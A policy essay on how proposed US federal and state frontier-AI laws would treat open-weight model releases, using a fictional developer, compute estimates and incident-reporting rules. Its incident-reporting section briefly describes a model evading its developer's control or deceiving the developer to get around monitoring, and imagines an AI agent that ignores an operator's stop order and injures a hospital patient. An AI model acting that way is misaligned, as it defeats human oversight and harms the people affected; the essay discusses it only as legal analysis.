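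The Secretary couldn't easily solve this with a second order, because section 8 authorises orders only against frontier developers, and a hobbyist with a downloaded copy almost certainly isn't one.

| | Order served September 1, before the upload | Order served October 1, after the upload |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield** | Must not post the weights | Must stop distributing them |
| **Larkfield's hosted service** | Can continue, if the order allows it | Can continue, if the order allows it |
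| **The site hosting Larkfield's page** | Has no file to remove | Probably must remove the file once it has notice |
| **People who downloaded the model** | None | Not bound if they act independently |
| **A version that Larkfield fine-tunes** | Covered | Covered |
| **A version that a stranger fine-tunes** | None | Covered on paper, but the order doesn't bind its maker |
| **Copies abroad** | None | Remain in use |

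A late order could still do some good. Many people who would have downloaded the model in October haven't done so yet, and some of them won't bother to look for another copy. But Larkfield would have a reasonable argument for ending the order. The Secretary must lift an order if the restricted activity wouldn't present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. Larkfield could say that its own page adds almost nothing to the risk when hundreds of copies are available elsewhere, and that argument would get stronger as the model spread.

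### Which state laws would survive

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt some state laws, and its sponsors have changed their approach to preemption more than once. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. Roll Call (2026) reported that their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

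One of its targets was California's AB 2013, a law on training data summaries that has no size threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would relieve open-source developers and startups by limiting transparency reporting to the frontier.

The July bill dropped the three-year limit but covered fewer subjects. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. AB 2013 would probably remain in force, because the summaries it requires aren't about catastrophic risk. Rep. Scott Peters, who supported the bill, praised it for replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform standards, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's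 office.

The July clause would displace the three states' disclosure laws, which don't restrict releases, but it might leave in place a state ban on unreasonably risky releases, like the one New York passed and repealed. Such a ban doesn't fit neatly into any of the clause's three subjects, though a court could still find that it conflicts with the federal scheme. A state licensing system would probably be displaced, because the clause covers certification or other approval as a condition of release. If Congress wants to protect open releases from state bans, it should write the clause differently.

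California may soon test this. Its outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended a state power to shut down a model in an emergency, along with continuing oversight by independent evaluators, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Under the July wording, Congress would displace the evaluators' oversight but possibly not the shutdown power. The recommendations are not law, and the legislature that would consider them returns on December 7.

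On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. It would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules and displace weaker ones, "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The article noted that the bill text had still not been released a week later. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Obernolte was still in talks with Trahan in early December but hadn't formally joined the new version.

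A floor is better for states that want stricter rules, but someone has to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the July bill's 72-hour deadline, but the bill has no equivalent to California's whistleblower rules. If courts compare the laws provision by provision, California would lose its deadline and keep its whistleblower rules. If they compare whole statutes, it is much less clear which law is more protective.

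The floor would also prevent one federal law from giving open-weight developers a single set of rules. A state could still order a developer to stop a release even if the developer had met every federal requirement.

### Approval before release

Under Section 8, a developer can release a model unless the Secretary intervenes, whereas an approval system blocks release until an official agrees. The difference matters most when officials are slow or unsure. If they do nothing, Larkfield can publish on September 15 under Section 8 but must wait under an approval system.

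Schiff's MONITOR Act takes the second approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model, and as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations. In September, Schiff had already called independent monitors inside AI companies a promising idea and argued that Congress should make all companies accept them, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

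The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Beyer and Jacobs also sponsored H.R. 8094, which exempts "fully open-source" models from its disclosures. The two bills are compatible because a developer that is open about its data might not need to publish a summary of it, but its model might still need a safety test.

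| | FRONTIER Act, July text | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts official review** | An apparent imminent catastrophic risk | A planned release | Planned internal or external deployment |
| **Who tests** | Mainly the developer; licensed private bodies assess very large developers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
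| **Who decides** | Secretary of Commerce | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce |
| **Standard** | No imminent catastrophic risk | Official approval | Government safety standards; not unacceptably dangerous |
| **If officials do nothing** | The developer can release the model | The developer must wait | The developer must wait for testing |
| **Open weights** | Posting them can require a new report; orders cover modified versions | Approval would come before an upload, unless the bill exempts open models | Testing would come before an upload, unless the bill exempts open models |

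Embedded evaluators would largely solve the information problem in the FRONTIER Act. They would know about Larkfield's plans in August because they would work on site. They could also test the model as downloaders would use it, without the filter or the refusals.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin only after 18 months. That is a long gap for open-weight models, because any model published during it would remain available after the testing system opened.

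Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A bill that creates new duties can still have that effect if it also limits the government's existing powers. If Hashim's criticism is right, Anthropic's draft is further from an approval system than any of the three bills in the table. Amodei's outline, published six weeks later, included government authority to block unsafe models, so the October draft may not reflect the company's current position.

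Other proposals are harder to apply to open weights. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu's bill would also cover an operator only if it had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A company that gives its weights away may never earn that much from them.

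Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which isn't yet a bill, would require AI companies to hold a public charter and get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't clear whether a research group that posts weights for free would need a charter.

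None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto a bill. He has resisted anything that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### When officials get it wrong

An official can mistakenly block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. Supporters of a power over release point out that only the first mistake is reversible. If the Secretary wrongly stops Larkfield in September, it can still publish in January, but nobody can take back weights that have already been published.

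This is a good argument for some delay, but it doesn't show that delay is always worth it. Let p be the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, r the share of that harm the delay would prevent, and D the cost of the delay. Then delay is worthwhile if:

p × r × H > D

Suppose, for illustration, that a 90-day delay would cost Larkfield and its users $20 million, and the feared attack would do $1 billion in damage. If software companies used the 90 days to repair their programs and prevented half the expected harm, the delay would be worthwhile for any p above 4%. If they did little and prevented a tenth of it, p would have to be above 20%.

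Officials know least about p, but it may be more useful to argue about r. A delay doesn't make a model safer by itself. If Larkfield posts the same weights in January and nobody has prepared, the Secretary has only postponed the attack. An order against open weights should therefore come with a plan for using the delay, such as giving defenders early access. The July text requires an order to describe corrective action by the developer, but section 8 has no similar requirement for anyone else.

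D can also include harm to security. If an order kept defenders from getting an open model like the one Hugging Face used after the July attack, it could cause some of the damage it was meant to prevent.

Officials may also have a bias towards caution, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice benefits they prevented. The FRONTIER Act partly corrects for this by making its orders expire unless officials make a new finding to continue them. An approval system would reinforce the bias, because a model would stay off the market until officials approved it.

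### When officials have other motives

A president could use the power to stop a release against a developer that had criticised the administration, or to give a favoured competitor a few months' lead. The July text would give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary would also appoint, but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

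The bill has several protections against this. The Secretary must give reasons, notify Congress within three days of an order, and publish final orders. But the duty to publish doesn't extend to provisional orders, so the public might not learn of a restriction for 45 days. The developer's hearing is before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except to hear claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Larkfield could therefore raise the free-speech objections to a ban on publishing weights before a final order, but it would have to wait for one to claim that the facts were wrong.

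A dishonest Secretary could harm a developer by delaying a release for forty-five days, even without winning in court, because a competitor can release a better model in that time.

The best reply is that the government already does this without any of these protections, as it did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any such restriction that didn't follow the procedure. For a company that fears political misuse, a law with deadlines and written findings could be better than no law.

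However, the protection depends on the reason officials give. If they restricted a model over espionage or foreign policy concerns without citing catastrophic risk, they could argue that section 8 didn't apply. An informal request would be even harder to challenge. The clause seems to cover such requests, since it extends to any action that has the effect of limiting a release, but a company that has quietly agreed to one is unlikely to sue.

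### When a delay becomes a ban

Defenders of open models also fear that a temporary power would turn into a permanent ban on open release. A closed developer can satisfy a regulator by improving its filter or limiting who can use the model. Larkfield can do neither with public weights. If the regulator's test is whether anyone could make the model dangerous, Larkfield might fail it every time.

The FRONTIER Act has no rule against open weights, but renewals could have the same effect. A provisional order, a final order and three renewals could together last 405 days. Requiring the Secretary to write a new finding every 90 days won't remove the danger from unfiltered weights in that time. By then, Larkfield's model would be old, and publishing it would do less for competition or research.

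An approval system could set a stricter and less visible bar for open-weight releases. Instead of banning open weights, an official could ask each developer to prove that its model would stay safe in anyone's hands, which no developer of a highly capable model can do at present.

The likely answer is to apply NTIA's test of marginal risk. If another open model is as good as Larkfield's at finding the same software flaws, there is little reason to keep blocking Larkfield. The July text comes close to this by requiring that an order be lifted when the activity no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But it doesn't say whether officials should consider what other models can do. Its definition excludes only information available from "a source other than a foundation model", so the Secretary could refuse to consider a rival open model that gives the same help.

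A bill could require that comparison in every finding and renewal. Restrictions on American open models would then end when foreign ones caught up, which some supporters of the power would dislike. But an order that continued after that point would deny the public Larkfield's model without reducing the danger.

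## Which open-weight developers the rules reach

The states' publication duties and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders begin to apply at a threshold of 10^26 operations. Larkfield's fictional model is just above that threshold. The best-known real open-weight models seem to fall well below it, so their developers may not have to publish a transparency report when they release the weights.

### Estimating a model's compute

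The rule of thumb introduced earlier multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two of these are used to process the token, when the model multiplies the weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

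6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is 38% of the threshold. Meta published both inputs, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Many of the largest open models now use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, called experts. Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It has 2.8 trillion weights, but only 104 billion are active for any one token. The estimate has to use the active weights, because the token doesn't pass through the others. Using the total would overstate K3's compute by a factor of about 27.

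DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights (49 billion active), on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

K3's training compute is harder to estimate because *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, gives the number of active weights but no token count. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3's total was between that and DeepSeek's 33 trillion, its initial training took between 1.0 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26 operations, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as V4 Pro.

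Other open models are further from the threshold. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models from November, has 23.6 billion active weights and would need about 700 trillion training tokens to reach it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American model released in August 2025, has 5.1 billion active weights and would need more than 3,000 trillion tokens.

### What the estimate leaves out

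These figures cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. SB 53 also counts the compute used in this stage, but developers rarely publish the amount.

V4 Pro would cross the threshold only if its later training used more than nine times as much compute as its first stage. For K3, at the top of the range above, the multiple would be almost four.

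A rough estimate suggests that K3's total computation is unlikely to have reached 10^26 operations. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual machines in which a model practises, across training and evaluation. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and learning from it takes about six. If each sandbox served a single attempt, the attempts would have had to average about 1.9 million tokens for K3 to reach 10^26, nearly twice as much text as the model can handle at once. A total that high is still possible, because long attempts can discard earlier text and some training needs no sandbox.

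The law is also unclear about which training compute counts. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine teacher models, then trained the final K3 to imitate them. DeepSeek did much the same with specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. SB 53 counts compute for reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A teacher and its student have separate weights, so a developer could argue that compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total.

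| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Compute before reinforcement learning | Developer's revenue above $500 million? | Status under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 405B** (Meta) | 405 billion (published) | 15.6 trillion (published) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Below the threshold |
| **Kimi K3** (Moonshot AI) | 104 billion (published) | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^25 | Unclear | Probably below |
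| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 49 billion (published) | 33 trillion (published) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Unclear | Almost certainly below |
| **K2-Horizon**, largest model | 23.6 billion (published) | 33 trillion (assumed) | 4.7 × 10^24 | Unclear | Almost certainly below |
| **gpt-oss-120b** (OpenAI) | 5.1 billion (published) | 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Below, although OpenAI is a large frontier developer |
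| **Larkfield's model** (fictional) | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Frontier model, with all the duties |

Revenue doesn't affect the result for any real model in the table, because a developer's size matters only once it has trained a frontier model. OpenAI has trained one, so it must publish a framework, but the framework need only cover its frontier models. If OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b today, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the model, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk wouldn't cover its statements about the model's dangers. The act encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report safety incidents involving smaller models.

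Outsiders disagree about how many models of any kind are above the threshold. The think tank Brookings has written that none are, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. It is wrong about the distance, since Llama 3.1 was already within a factor of three of the threshold in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought a few models had crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

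An open-weight model is most likely to cross the threshold soon if a company publishes the weights of an older closed model, as xAI has done with earlier versions of Grok. Even then, the company might not owe a report. If it first offered the model to customers before 2026, when SB 53 took effect, it owed no report at the time, and the model would no longer be "new" when the company released the weights.

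### Companies that modify someone else's model

A business that fine-tunes Larkfield's model for a few hours probably isn't a frontier developer, because it uses so little compute itself. It's less clear whether a company that does much more training counts as one.

Suppose a robotics company downloads Llama 3.1 405B and trains it further with 7 × 10^25 operations. California's law adds Meta's original training run to the later work, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself. On the most natural reading of the law, neither would be a frontier developer, and nobody would have to report on the model.

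The Attorney General could argue that Meta's compute counts toward the robotics company's total. SB 53's test is whether a person has used enough compute to meet the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those specifications include the rule that adds the compute from the original training run. The Attorney General would have to read that rule as applying to the person as well as the model. But then Larkfield's compute would also count toward the total of someone who spent an afternoon fine-tuning its model. A court would probably reject this reading, because the California Legislature wrote in the act's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

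The narrower reading also leaves a loophole for corporate groups. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but not their compute. One subsidiary could train a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another could do the reinforcement learning. A court might treat this as a sham, but the text doesn't clearly forbid it.

The FRONTIER Act wouldn't settle the question, because its House text defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, without saying whose compute counts. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. A similar threshold would cover the robotics company and leave out the hobbyist, as long as it applied to any base model.

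### Foreign developers

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model and has no exception for foreign companies. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, without specifying where that party must be. If Moonshot trained a successor to K3 above the threshold and posted the weights where Californians could download them, the literal text would require a transparency report.

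Courts might not read the law that broadly. California's courts generally presume that a state statute doesn't apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature has made clear that it does. The Attorney General would answer that offering a model to Californians is conduct inside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. That helps the state, but pork producers can send different meat to different states, while a developer that posts weights publicly can't easily keep them from Californians.

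A California court would also need jurisdiction over the company, which usually depends on whether the company deliberately did business in the state. Uploading free weights to an American website is weak evidence of that, but Moonshot also sells access to K3, and paying customers are better evidence. K3's licence may create further ties because, according to Willison (2026), it requires certain hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use the model commercially.

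Even if California won in court, it might not be able to collect the fine. A company without property or customers in the United States could ignore a $1 million penalty, and courts generally don't enforce another country's public penalties. The duty would matter most to foreign developers that want American business.

New York's law is clearer about where it applies, since it covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The FRONTIER Act would cover companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company with American users, but neither measure makes it easier to collect a fine in China.

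The revenue threshold could also lead to different requirements for foreign developers with equally capable models. It counts worldwide revenue, so the Chinese technology group Alibaba would qualify as a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models and found that 19.2% were Alibaba's Qwen models. A start-up with an equally capable model and little revenue would only have to publish the basic report, which does not cover catastrophic risk.

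### Websites and companies that host weights

Most people get open models from a company that didn't train them. Some of these companies let users download the weights, while others run the model and charge for its answers. According to Willison, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, on the day Moonshot released the model's weights. NVIDIA (2026) later offered K3 as a trial service and noted that it was a third party's model.

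Under SB 53's definition, all these hosts deploy the model, because they make it available to others. But only a frontier developer has to publish a report, and a company doesn't become one by hosting someone else's weights. If Larkfield never published its report, a website that distributed the model wouldn't be breaking California's law.

The answer is less clear for a host that has trained a frontier model of its own. SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to publish a report before "deploying a new frontier model", but doesn't expressly limit this to models the developer trained. Suppose a large cloud company has its own frontier model and starts selling access to Larkfield's in September. Read literally, the law might require the cloud company to report on Larkfield's model, including any tests the company had done under its own framework.

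The legislature probably didn't intend this. The cloud company's framework only has to cover its own frontier models, and the company could say that Larkfield's model wasn't new by September. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by placing the duty on "the frontier developer of such model".

Exempting hosts makes sense, because a host usually can't describe tests it didn't run. But the exemption leaves California with no simple way to act against a foreign developer that ignores the law. A modest alternative would be to require large hosts to check that a frontier model has a transparency report and link to it. Hosts would then need to determine which models are above the threshold, which can be hard, as with K3.

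### Compute against other thresholds

The gap for smaller models is partly deliberate. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by narrowing SB 53 to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold and by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

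That problem may have arisen sooner than legislators expected. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot's K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one benchmark, and second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents. If the estimate above is right, Moonshot trained K3 with at most about a fifth of the threshold compute. These benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but they show that compute has become a poor guide to general ability.

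The mismatch dates back to at least June 2025, when a report by Bommasani and colleagues defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Its examples included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which all have open weights. QwQ-32B has only about 32 billion weights, so it would have needed more than 500 trillion training tokens to count as a frontier model under the law that followed.

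Efficiency gains will probably widen the gap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's, meaning that K3 gets the same improvement from 40% of the compute. If developers repeated that gain twice, they could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only 1.6 × 10^25. The efficiency figure is Moonshot's claim about its own product, and the gain may not repeat. But even smaller gains would make the threshold less useful each year.

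Lowering the threshold would help for a while. At 10^25, the level above which the EU presumes "systemic risk", the rules would cover Llama 3.1 405B and probably K3. Without counting reinforcement learning, V4 Pro would fall 3% short, a gap well within the error of the estimate. DeepSeek's duties could then depend on how it counted the training of its specialist models.

Other developers are starting to exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. A law-firm article on JD Supra cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of those would eventually be ordinary products, which is a reason to raise the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise it but not lower it, even though the Act tells the official to consider efficiency gains. If an efficient open model below 10^26 turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary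 would have to ask Congress to change the law.

A capability threshold would measure what lawmakers care about. The usual objection is that developers can't know in advance whether they are covered. This matters for duties that apply during training, but a developer can test a finished model before deciding to post its weights, which is early enough for a transparency report. A harder problem is that a developer could avoid coverage by testing its model badly. Official tests would help, but developers would need to see enough of them to know what to expect. The classified benchmarks under the June 2026 executive order don't give developers that information.

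Revenue is a particularly poor measure of the risk from open models. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the Federal Reserve's extra scrutiny of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets. A bank's size is part of the danger, because more people lose money if it fails. But a developer that gives its model away can earn almost nothing even if the model runs on millions of computers.

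Spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a company can afford to test its models. But the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to meet tests for both, so a laboratory that spends billions on open models and earns little would avoid the duties for large developers. A spending test would also miss capable models that are cheap to develop, and American officials would struggle to check a foreign company's accounts.

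When choosing between these options, California's Department of Technology must consider, under SB 53, whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders can't easily check it, at least until developers publish their token counts and the compute they use for reinforcement learning.

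The department could recommend keeping 10^26 as the automatic threshold and also requiring a report for any release below it that matches a model already above it on official tests of dangerous abilities. The added rule would cover K3 only if K3 was close to the leading closed models in the ways that matter for catastrophic risk.

### Evidence that would settle whether the gap matters

The most useful evidence would come from testing K3 and closed models above the threshold on the dangers listed in the laws. Evaluators would remove K3's refusals, run the closed models without their filters, and measure how much each model helped people plan a biological weapon and how far each got in a cyberattack on its own. If K3 did about as well as the closed models, California would be requiring reports on them but not on an equally dangerous model that nobody can withdraw. If K3 did much worse, the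 threshold would be working, regardless of the general benchmark results.

The gap would also matter less if developers below the threshold published the same information voluntarily. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026, 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But in the safety sections, developers often wrote general disclaimers without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed. The number of downloads was almost unrelated to how thorough the documentation was, so popularity doesn't seem to push developers to disclose more. The researchers counted safety-related keywords, which is a crude measure, and many of the 500 models are too small to pose a catastrophic risk. A better study would compare the reports for a few of the most capable open models, item by item, with what SB 53 requires of large developers.

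The reports due from California's agencies by January 1, 2027 may help a little. The Department of Technology could include a comparison of this kind in its advice on the thresholds. But if the state's summary of safety incidents lists none involving K3 or V4 Pro, that will be very weak evidence that those models are safe, because nobody was required to report any.

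## Whether disclosure duties discourage open release

Few if any open-weight models now exceed the threshold in the three state laws. As more do, opponents of disclosure rules expect the rules to deter companies from publishing weights. The text of the laws treats open and closed developers alike, but opponents worry that open developers will find the same duties harder to meet because they cannot log, filter or shut off use of their models.

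The design of the transparency laws limits how much they discourage open release. Their main duties begin when a developer deploys a model, and offering it as a hosted service counts as deployment, so a developer can't avoid a transparency report by keeping the weights private. A duty discourages open release only if complying costs more, or carries more legal risk, for a model people can download than for one they can only use online.

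### Duties before release

The framework, the transparency report and the summaries of internal-use risks are the same documents for both kinds of developer. Larkfield may well spend more on testing before September than it did before March, because a careful company would check what the model can do with its refusals removed. But none of the three laws specifically requires that test, so Larkfield has to run it only if it has committed to it in its own framework.

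Developers no longer have to secure weights once they have published them, so the security duty is lighter for open releases. A record-keeping duty is harder to apply to open models but adds little burden. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the model "is deployed plus 5 years". A hosted service ends on a known date, while Larkfield's deployment of the open version probably ends when it takes down its own download page, although copies will stay in use elsewhere. If Larkfield isn't sure, it can keep the report.

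### Incidents in copies the developer doesn't run

The objection seems most plausible for incident reporting, because Larkfield can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, and publishing the weights affects each differently.

The clause covering unauthorised access, modification or theft that causes death or injury was written with break-ins in mind. If Larkfield publishes its weights under a licence that lets anyone change them, it has authorised almost every modification in advance. But if the licence forbids removing the safeguards, someone who removes them and then injures a person has arguably made an unauthorised modification, and Larkfield would have to report it. On that reading, a developer could reduce its reporting duties by dropping the restrictions from its licence, which legislators can't have wanted.

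Larkfield would have to report harm from a catastrophic risk even if the harm came from a copy of its model on someone else's server. An event that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars in damage would be in the news, although the coverage might not identify the model.

The laws cover loss of control that causes death or injury, but they don't specify who has to lose control. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its "frontier developer or user", so loss of control by someone who downloaded the model probably counts.

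Deception of the developer covers only cases where the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's own controls or monitoring. After September, this can happen only in copies that Larkfield runs itself.

It's less clear whether a copy that a stranger has fine-tuned is still one of Larkfield's models. The duty applies to incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the act. Trade associations had requested an exclusion for substantially modified models, but the final act doesn't include one. This is weak evidence that modified copies are covered, since legislators may have thought the exclusion unnecessary.

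When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, her memo said that a developer's report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party "may describe limitations" on what the developer knows, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The memo refers to "an incident report, if any", so it doesn't settle whether the developer has to file one. The amendment that followed, as introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), omits the memo's sentence about these reports.

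The omission probably doesn't matter much, because the incident report is short. Suppose an AI agent built on a downloaded copy ignores its operator's instruction to stop and disables a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient. The hospital emails the evidence to the contact address in Larkfield's transparency report. Larkfield then has 72 hours in New York and Illinois to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in a short, plain statement. It can do this without logs, and can amend the incident report if it learns more.

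None of the laws requires Larkfield to search for incidents in copies it doesn't run. The deadlines start only once Larkfield knows of an incident or, in New York and Illinois, has good reason to believe that one has occurred. So Larkfield couldn't safely ignore the hospital's email.

A large developer must follow its own framework, so it may still give itself a duty to search. If Larkfield's framework promises weekly checks of public databases of cyberattacks, Larkfield must carry them out. It can keep a promise to suspend any account involved in an attack for its hosted service, but not for downloaded copies. It should therefore revise its framework before September to describe what it can still do, such as warning users, asking websites to remove dangerous versions and helping investigators.

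A closed developer will often have more incidents to report than an open one, because it can find more of them in its logs. Companies that run downloaded copies may have logs too, but CSIS notes that California's and New York's laws impose obligations only on model developers. As a result, officials learn less about incidents involving those copies, but Larkfield's burden does not increase.

| Duty | Hosted service | Published weights | Heavier for |
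|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Covers controls on the service | Can be limited to what the developer still controls | Neither |
| **Transparency report** | Due at launch | Due at launch, but perhaps not if the model was already hosted | Neither |
| **Securing weights** | Lasts as long as the weights are private | Ends at upload | Closed developers |
| **Reporting incidents** | Logs reveal some incidents | Developer depends on what others tell it | Usually closed developers |
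| **Reporting unauthorised modification** | Mainly break-ins | Little remains under a permissive licence; unclear under a restrictive one | Depends on the licence |
| **Reporting deception of the developer** | Any use the developer monitors | Only copies the developer runs | Closed developers |
| **Making accurate statements about risk** | Outsiders can check some claims | Outsiders can check many more | Open developers |

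### Where open developers face more legal risk

The ban on misleading statements may be harder on open developers. If Larkfield writes that its model can't produce a working attack on power-grid software, anyone can download the weights, fine-tune them and test the claim. A closed developer could make the same claim and face much less scrutiny. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect Larkfield if it tested the model properly, but it would still have to defend itself, so its lawyers might prefer a vaguer report.

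A risk summary could also become evidence in a private lawsuit. New York's amended act does not let victims sue under it, but it preserves their rights under other laws. Someone injured by an attack could sue Larkfield for negligence and use its transparency report to show that the company foresaw the danger. A closed developer could respond that it ran a filter and banned abusive accounts, while Larkfield could say only that it tested the model and chose to publish it despite the risk.

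This argument for a deterrent effect is stronger than any based on paperwork, but it has limits. A court could usually order a company to hand over its internal tests even if no law required it to publish them. Larkfield would also have a strong defence if a third party had deliberately removed the safeguards. The bigger danger may be that companies test less so that plaintiffs have nothing to find.

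New York could also add duties that are harder for open developers to meet. Its new office may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. If the office asked companies how they had corrected a model for every user, Larkfield couldn't give a satisfactory answer.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of compliance costs are rough, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls them "notoriously unreliable" in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. AEI instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that other rules would require. It used a similar method for the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, which reports that the models' earlier estimates were often close to the official ones but predicted higher continuing costs. The estimates may have been close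 only because the models' training data included similar official estimates.

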